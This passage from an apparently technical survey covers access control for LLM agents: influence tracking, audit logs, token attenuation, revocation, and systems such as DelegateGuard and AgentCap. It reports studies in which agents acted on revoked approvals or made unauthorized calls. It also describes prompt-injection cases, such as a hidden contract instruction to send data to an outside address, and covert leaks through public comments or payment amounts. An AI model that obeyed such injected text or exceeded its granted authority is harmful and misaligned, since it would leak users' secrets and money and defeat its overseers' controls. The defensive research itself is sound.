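`DC(a)` is the set of people and agents whose information reached action *a*, and `P(u, a)` means that *u* currently has permission to take action *a*. The permissions come from the organization's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a separate policy.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Ava chose the action and Ben's report supplied the value, so Conflux requires both Ava and Ben to have permission to update the record. It doesn't need to detect whether Ben's report contains an attack.

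The rule limits an action to the rights that everyone involved shares, as does IPC Inspection, the repair proposed for Android. IPC Inspection exempted replies, but Conflux also counts the author of every document and tool result that reaches the model.

Conflux therefore has the drawback that the exemption avoided. After an agent reads a stranger's email, it can do only what the stranger may do, so the order of reading matters. An agent that has to send Ava's report and summarize Ben's can send Ava's first and open Ben's afterward, or read Ben's in a separate branch. Reordering the steps doesn't help the invoice assistant, because the payment depends on the supplier's email and the supplier has no permission to make payments. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave open when a system may safely drop someone from the set.

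They prove that the rule prevents actions that any recorded influencer lacks permission for, under five assumptions:

- Every action with an outside effect passes through the check.
- The records identify everyone whose input influenced the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one that passed the check, under permissions that are still current.
- The set of influencers is known and not empty.

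The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the set omits the attacker. An attacker who controls a mail gateway could also deliver one genuine message and hold back another that contradicts it, and the records would show only the author of the delivered message.

The guarantee is also limited to the kind of action, so it doesn't cover whether an amount or recipient is sensible. An employee with permission to make payments could still cause a fraudulent one. Conflux also checks arguments, but the proof doesn't establish that those checks are adequate. There is little practical evidence so far. The available AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions or how much legitimate work it prevents.

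### Influence that leaves no copied text

Conflux needs a record of who influenced an action, but influence can be hard to see in a log. Suppose a poisoned search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address. The agent sends its own findings, and the body of the message contains none of the attacker's words, so a search for copied text would miss the connection.

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for such connections after the agent has finished. For each sensitive call, it takes the outside sources that came earlier and runs a series of tests:

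1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source.
2. It looks for overlapping text.
3. It compares meanings, first with the whole source and then with smaller parts, to detect paraphrases.
4. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

A "no" in the last step suggests that the source caused the call. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent several times, because the model only predicts what the agent would have done. NeuroTaint also saves labels with an agent's stored notes, so it can trace a report back to a document the agent read days earlier.

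The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside data influenced a sensitive call in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. It detected 37 of the 40 cases in which the data influenced the call without any text being copied. Most of its misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or stored and retrieved later.

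A version of FIDES missed 92 of the 200 real flows and raised 106 false alarms. This comparison needs caution because NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find, whereas FIDES was designed to block unsafe calls. The FIDES version also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks.

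The false-alarm rate of 8 percent could also be a burden in production, where real leaks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tasks contain a leak. At the measured rates, NeuroTaint would find about 9 of them and raise about 800 false alarms. Ordinary tasks might cause fewer false alarms, since many of the harmless test scenarios were designed to resemble leaks. An investigator who already knows about a harmful payment has an easier job, because they only need to test the sources behind that payment.

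### What a log must record

An investigator can trace a leak only if the log contains the necessary facts, and ordinary agent logs often don't. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a review which found that existing agent records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. They also cite a test in which the best of three methods identified the step responsible for a failure in only 14 percent of cases.

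They propose a record for every transfer of information, including transfers to the agent's context, its memory and subagents. The table shows the main fields for a fraudulent payment by the invoice assistant.

| Field | What it might show |
|---|---|
| source, labels and hash of each input | email 17 came from outside the company and was untrusted |
| inputs behind each summary, message or saved note | the task sent to the finance subagent drew on email 17 |
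| acting agent, the person it acted for and the permission in use | the finance subagent used the company's bank login |
| exact action and arguments | 400 went to account THIEF-999 |
| checks, their results and any approval, with the number of uses | the agent used one approval for two payments |
| time, step, session and hash of the previous record | the order of events, and whether anyone altered the log |

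The last field holds a fingerprint of the previous record. This makes the log a *hash chain*, which breaks if someone changes or deletes a record. Signatures make it harder to rebuild the chain after an edit. The agent must not be able to write to the log directly, and the code around the model has to create each record, because a manipulated model might misreport what it read. That code should also determine the source of a tool result from the call that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a single planted line of text defeated a check that trusted the source named in the tool's output.

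An agent has to preserve labels when it shortens its context or reorganizes its memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, researchers found cases where a stored claim lost the restrictions that came with its source. A stranger's suggestion could then look like company policy in a later session. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

A complete log contains the same secrets as the agent's context, so it needs protection too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping fingerprints in the main log and the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. If a saved note draws on an earlier conversation, that conversation must stay in the store as long as the note exists. Otherwise, an investigator could trace a payment back to the note but not to the person whose email led to it.

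## Narrowing delegated authority to close leaks

Run-time checks stop a bad call after an agent proposes it. A more lasting repair is to give each agent less authority to misuse. When an agent hands work to a subagent, it can pass on narrower rights than its own, which security engineers call *attenuation*. It is hard to choose limits that remove the leak and still let the assistant do its job.

### The subset rule

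A child's rights should lie within its parent's. A grant usually describes rights through several limits, and each of the child's limits has to fit inside the parent's:

```
actions(child)    ⊆ actions(parent)
resources(child)  ⊆ resources(parent)
recipients(child) ⊆ recipients(parent)
amounts(child)    ⊆ amounts(parent)
times(child)      ⊆ times(parent)
depth(child)      < depth(parent)
```

Here `amounts` is the set of sums the agent may pay, so the set for a ceiling of 400 is contained in the set for a ceiling of 500. `times` is the period in which the grant is valid, and `depth` is the number of further handovers it allows. The depth must decrease with each handover, so every chain of delegation ends.

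Suppose an agent may pay any verified supplier up to 500 this week. It can start a child agent that may pay only ACME, up to 400, within the next ten minutes, and may not delegate further. If the parent tries to add a payee that the parent itself may not pay, the software rejects the grant before the child has read anything.

Children that each satisfy the subset rule can together exceed their parent's authority. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that may buy one item and starts two children, each of which may buy one item, so together they can buy two. The children therefore need a shared record of how many purchases remain, and the software has to check and reserve the item in one indivisible step. Retries can also break the limit. A service can recognize a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent that gets no answer may rewrite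 its plan and send a request with a new identifier.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

A *macaroon* is a token that anyone holding it can restrict but nobody can widen. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced it in 2014 for cloud services. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the key. A payment service with the secret key `K` could build a token like this:

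```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "tool = pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 500")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "payee = ACME-001")
```

1. The service computes `s2` and gives the parent agent the token's name, the first two restrictions and `s2`.
2. The parent adds the restriction on the payee, computes `s3`, and gives the child all three restrictions and `s3`.
3. The child can add more restrictions in the same way. To remove the one on the payee it would need `s2`, which it can't compute from `s3`.
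4. When the child asks for a payment, the service recomputes the chain from `K`, compares the result with `s3`, and checks every restriction against the call.

A call has to satisfy every restriction, so adding one can't expand the set of allowed calls. The subset rule therefore holds automatically for everything the restrictions cover. If the existing restriction is "amount <= 500" and a parent mistakenly adds "amount <= 900", the limit stays at 500.

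The child must not be able to find the parent's wider token, so the code around the model should store tokens outside the conversation. Stolen tokens should also be unusable. *Delegation Without Trust* describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python that ties each token to one holder and issues a new, narrower token at each handover. In scripted tests, it blocked all four of the study's attacks, which had succeeded without it. *CAPMAS* (2026) instead lets agents add restrictions without contacting the issuer, which removes a central bottleneck.

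Restrictions can also disappear between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The software then obtains a general credential for sending mail. The mail service validates the credential and would deliver the summary to Bob too, because nothing it received limits delivery to Alice. The service, or code in front of it, has to check the restriction.

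### Switching a right off

A token with an expiry time can outlive its purpose by minutes or hours. To withdraw a right at once, a parent can keep the real tool and give the child a *revocable forwarder*, like the caretaker through which Alice let Bob use Carol's services:

```
function make_forwarder(tool):
    active = true
    forward(args) = if active: tool(args), else: refuse
    revoke()      = set active to false
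    return forward, revoke
```

The child receives `forward` and the parent keeps `revoke`. The child never holds a direct reference to the tool, so it can't use the tool after the parent calls `revoke`.

PORTICO applies the same idea to coding agents. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) traces a task in which an agent has to change a second file partway through. PORTICO checks the agent's request against a written task contract and issues temporary handles for reading and editing that file. When the tests pass, it removes the handles from the agent's tools and rejects any later attempt to use them. PORTICO rejected all ten such attempts in an experiment, while a version without revocation allowed them all. Since the comparison version had no way to revoke handles, the result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often agents misuse old rights.

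If several agents run at once, a call might pass a forwarder's `active` test just before the parent revokes the right and take effect just after. The software has to repeat the test immediately before the effect, or make the test and the effect a single step.

### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) combines the subset rule with revocation. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. Trusted code outside the model turns this task into a grant, which lists a purpose, types of data, operations, recipients and a delegation depth. The orchestrator then gives the formatting to a worker, but the contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The worker's share of the grant allows only the user as a recipient, so the monitor blocks the transfer. If the user cancels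 the task, the monitor revokes the grant and every grant derived from it.

In one test, two small open models read injected instructions and proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every proposal, but any correct implementation would have done so because the attacker's actions were all outside the grant.

A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's rights. The researchers also ran complete workflows and compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives: no defense, a fixed list of allowed recipients, labels that limit where data may flow, and a filter that blocks any message containing the secret.

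| Defense | Attacks that leaked, of 26 | Harmless tasks blocked, of 5 | Leak rate in whole workflows | Harmless workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Data labels | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Output filter | 0 | 4 | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list on these measures, but it blocked ten other actions that the fixed list allowed. In five of these cases, a worker tried to act after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed recipient. A company whose agents never keep running after their tasks end and handle only one kind of data may therefore gain little over a fixed list.

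The 20 percent leak rate depends on the choice of the five workflows. Only code review had a recipient visible to outsiders, a public comment. In a separate test with longer conversations, DelegateGuard leaked in 9 of 45 attacked runs, and those 9 were all of the attacked code reviews in the test.

### Why an allowed public recipient still leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind could have stopped those leaks. Their argument covers any monitor that decides from the agent, purpose, operation, data labels, recipient and chain of grants, without considering what a message contains or how much data it carries. Applied to code review, it has four steps:

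1. The policy allows an agent to post a harmless comment in a public repository, so the monitor permits it.
2. Replace the comment's text with a secret, and keep everything that the monitor checks the same.
3. The monitor's decision can't depend on the text, so it permits this comment too.
4. An outsider reads the comment and learns the secret.

The second step works only if the secret carries labels that the policy allows. This was possible in the tests because the policy let embargoed vulnerability data appear in review comments, and because agents declared their own labels. If trusted software assigned the labels, a monitor could still keep a customer's address out of a code review, but it could not stop an agent from disclosing too much of the data that the review is allowed to mention.

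Closing this gap requires checking the content itself. The output filter in the table did that but blocked four of five harmless tasks, so a company would probably use one only where outsiders can see the recipient.

Narrow grants also don't control what agents tell each other. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a trade document whose owner forbids subagents from looking up the buyer's identity. The monitor denies a subagent's lookup, but the parent agent can do the lookup itself and paste the answer into the subagent's prompt. The subagent then has authority without permission, because it gets information it isn't allowed to look up. An auditor who narrows a subagent's tools should therefore keep the message edge from parent to subagent in the graph.

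### AgentCap

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) issues a signed token for each call it approves. Under the paper's banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call, and requires the agent to have permission to check the balance first. The recipient's account must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If it appears only in an email or document that the agent read, AgentCap does not issue the token.

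An agent (the parent) can delegate its token to another agent (the child) in the same session. The child's token covers the same action and resource as the parent's, can't allow more calls or last longer, and must have less remaining delegation depth. The parent signs the delegation. Before each call, a gateway follows the chain from the child's token back to the original and checks every signature, limit and revocation. This method is less flexible than the general subset rule, because a parent with access to all transfers can't use it to give a child access to only some of them.

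| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are strong results for the limits on single calls, although each figure comes from one run. They provide little evidence about delegation, because the attacks target one agent at a time. The evidence for the signed chains is that AgentCap refused all nine scripted attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in another session. Some of the single-agent attacks that still worked used arguments that the policy didn't restrict, or values from fields that nobody had marked as untrusted.

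AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. By default, an agent loses its right to write after two suspicious events and all its rights after three. A stranger might therefore be able to disable a company's assistant by sending an email that prompts a few forbidden calls.

### The invoice assistant, repaired

The invoice assistant had three leaks. An outsider could cause a payment, make the assistant send mail, or receive the text of the contracts. The company now limits `pay` to verified suppliers and 500 per payment, and `send_mail` to the user's own address. Ordinary code enforces both limits, as in ScopeGate.

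To represent this in the graph, the auditor splits each tool in two. `pay_listed` and `mail_user` stand for calls within the limits, and `pay_other` and `mail_other` for all other calls. No agent may call the last two. These facts replace the three that gave access to `pay` and `send_mail` and connected `send_mail` to outside mailboxes:

```
may_call(finance, pay_listed).
may_call(orchestrator, mail_user).
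writes_to(mail_user, user_mail).
is_read_by(user_mail, user).
```

Running the same calculation again gives:

| Round | Starting from `outsider` | Starting from `contracts` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `inbox` | `read_contracts`, `orchestrator` |
| 2 | `reader` | `finance`, `mail_user` |
| 3 | `orchestrator` | `pay_listed`, `user_mail` |
| 4 | `finance`, `read_contracts`, `mail_user` | `user` |
| 5 | `pay_listed`, `user_mail` | nothing new |
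| 6 | `user` | |
| 7 | nothing new | |

The path from the contracts to the outsider is gone. The outsider can still reach a payment and a message, but only the limited kinds. No assistant that pays emailed invoices can satisfy the original policy, which said that outsiders may not cause any payment. The company therefore has to reword the policy to forbid outsiders from reaching `pay_other` and `mail_other`. Under the new wording, none of the three forbidden paths remains.

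An outsider can still influence several things:

- *The message to the user.* A stranger's email can shape the summary, and might persuade the user to approve a new supplier.
- *Payments to real suppliers.* A fake invoice can make the company pay ACME money it doesn't owe. A stranger gains nothing from this, but a dishonest supplier would.
- *The number of payments.* The ceiling applies to each payment, so 20 fake invoices could cost 10,000.

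The invoice-number lookup suggested earlier for the accounts agent can shrink the last two, if the code also takes the amount from the company's purchase records and marks each invoice as paid. An outsider can still affect which genuine invoice the company pays first.

That lookup also closes most of a leak that the graph doesn't show. A supplier can see the payments it receives, so `pay_listed` has a recipient outside the company, and the proof about public recipients applies. If a manipulated agent chooses the amount, it has 50,000 options from 0.01 to 500.00, so one payment could carry about 15 bits, enough to reveal a four-digit price from a competitor's contract.

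The orchestrator assigns work to the finance subagent, but under the subset rule it cannot grant the subagent the right to pay because it does not have that right itself. Giving the orchestrator `pay` would be risky because it reads reports about strangers' emails. It is safer for the company's code to grant `pay` directly to the finance subagent and for the orchestrator to send only the task.

### Who writes the limits

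All these repairs depend on someone choosing the right limits. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by adding one outside web address to the original grant "for convenience". DelegateGuard enforced the grant correctly, but 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Some other mistakes blocked harmless tasks instead. When the grant lacked a necessary operation, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 of them.

People can write good limits for a fixed job such as paying invoices, but this is harder when users can type any request. *CAPMAS* calls it intractable to derive perfectly minimal rights from free text, and looks up suitable restrictions instead. Progent has a model write the policy for each task. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o, it completed 68 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 78 percent for AgentCap's handwritten policies. Progent's failures often occurred because the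 generated policy had not anticipated a legitimate value.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) shows that training can improve how a main agent chooses which tools and files to give each subagent. Ordinary records of past work are poor training material because they show which files a subagent opened but not which ones it needed. The researchers therefore started from skills, the packages of instructions described earlier, which often list the tools and files for each step. They generated 4,413 example runs and kept the 2,871 that a second model judged correct.

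| Measure, for a 35-billion-parameter model | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

Precision falls when the main agent grants access that a subagent doesn't need. The trained model granted less unnecessary access and finished more tasks, but its file permissions were still far from minimal. A prompt injection in an email could also influence which permissions a trained model grants, so the model should only be able to tighten limits that people have set.

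Lee and Lee go further and argue that agents may draft policies but should never put one into force. Their experiments also show why a human reviewer has to look beyond the policy's text. Of 90 test edits to a data-sharing agreement, six changed only how sensitive a field was. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but a program that compared the policy texts flagged none. Similarly, adding an account to the invoice assistant's list of verified suppliers lets a new person receive money without changing the rule for `pay_listed`.

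Careful review takes people's time, so a company should focus it on actions where mistakes are permanent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls for actions that can't be undone, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than for a draft. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for later calls that fall within the same decision, which would give people fewer requests to read.

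### Revocation in the middle of a task

If the user cancels the invoice run while the finance subagent is working, stopping the program may not stop the payments. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has already put a message in another system's queue. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and detects that the local process has ended, but the remote system then still handles the message and carries out the action.

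One proposal is to retire the original grant and place a *fence* at every service that can carry out actions under it, which makes the service refuse later actions based on that grant. In small scripted tests, a scheduled action still went through in three runs without the fence, two of which used only cancellation. In the runs with a fence, the service refused the action. If a service offers neither a fence nor a reliable record of what it has done, the protocol reports the result as unknown.

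Agents can't be relied on to notice that an approval has been revoked. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models that had read an approval before its owner revoked it. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. In a further test with coding agents, a service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 releases with revoked approvals, while one that checked the approval at the moment of release refused them all. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents released to a test site for which they had separate permission, so the check did not stop all useful work.

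Revocation can also remove too much. Suppose the company authorizes agent 1, which authorizes agent 2. If the company then revokes agent 1's permission, agent 2 should lose access too, unless the company has also authorized it directly. A list of who may do what before the revocation is identical in both cases, so it can't determine whether agent 2 should keep access. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that with ten agents, at least 2^45 different sets of grants, about 35 trillion, can look the same in terms of who can reach whom. The software therefore has to record who granted each right. Storage isn't an obstacle, since a database needs only 45 bits to tell 2^45 sets apart.

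That record should not depend on a model's memory. When two models kept their own notes of grants and revocations, they answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs of test cases correctly. With an exact record, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. In another test, a model made eight unauthorized attempts under each of two checks. All eight took effect when the check could only advise the model, and none did when it could block the attempts.

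Ibrahim and Li avoid storing a separate list of agents' permissions. Their overlay works out the answer from current relations at each request:

`agents with access = agents active in the resource's scope ∩ agents with a valid chain from a person who has access`

They prove that every access an agent obtains has both an active session and such a person behind it. If an administrator deletes the only delegation in the chain, the agent's next request fails. The typical check took less than 7 milliseconds even with about 786,000 stored relations, although average times in the largest tests were roughly double those without the overlay. A chain can become invalid during a long task, so the check has to run before each action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that a revocation should interrupt agents already working.

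No check can recall a request or information that an agent has already sent. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a future read, which revocation can block, from a submitted request, which only the receiving service can cancel, and from information that a recipient already has. If the finance subagent requested a payment and got no reply before the user canceled, revocation prevents a retry, but the company still doesn't know whether the bank paid. It should keep that sum reserved until the bank confirms what happened, so that another agent doesn't spend it again.
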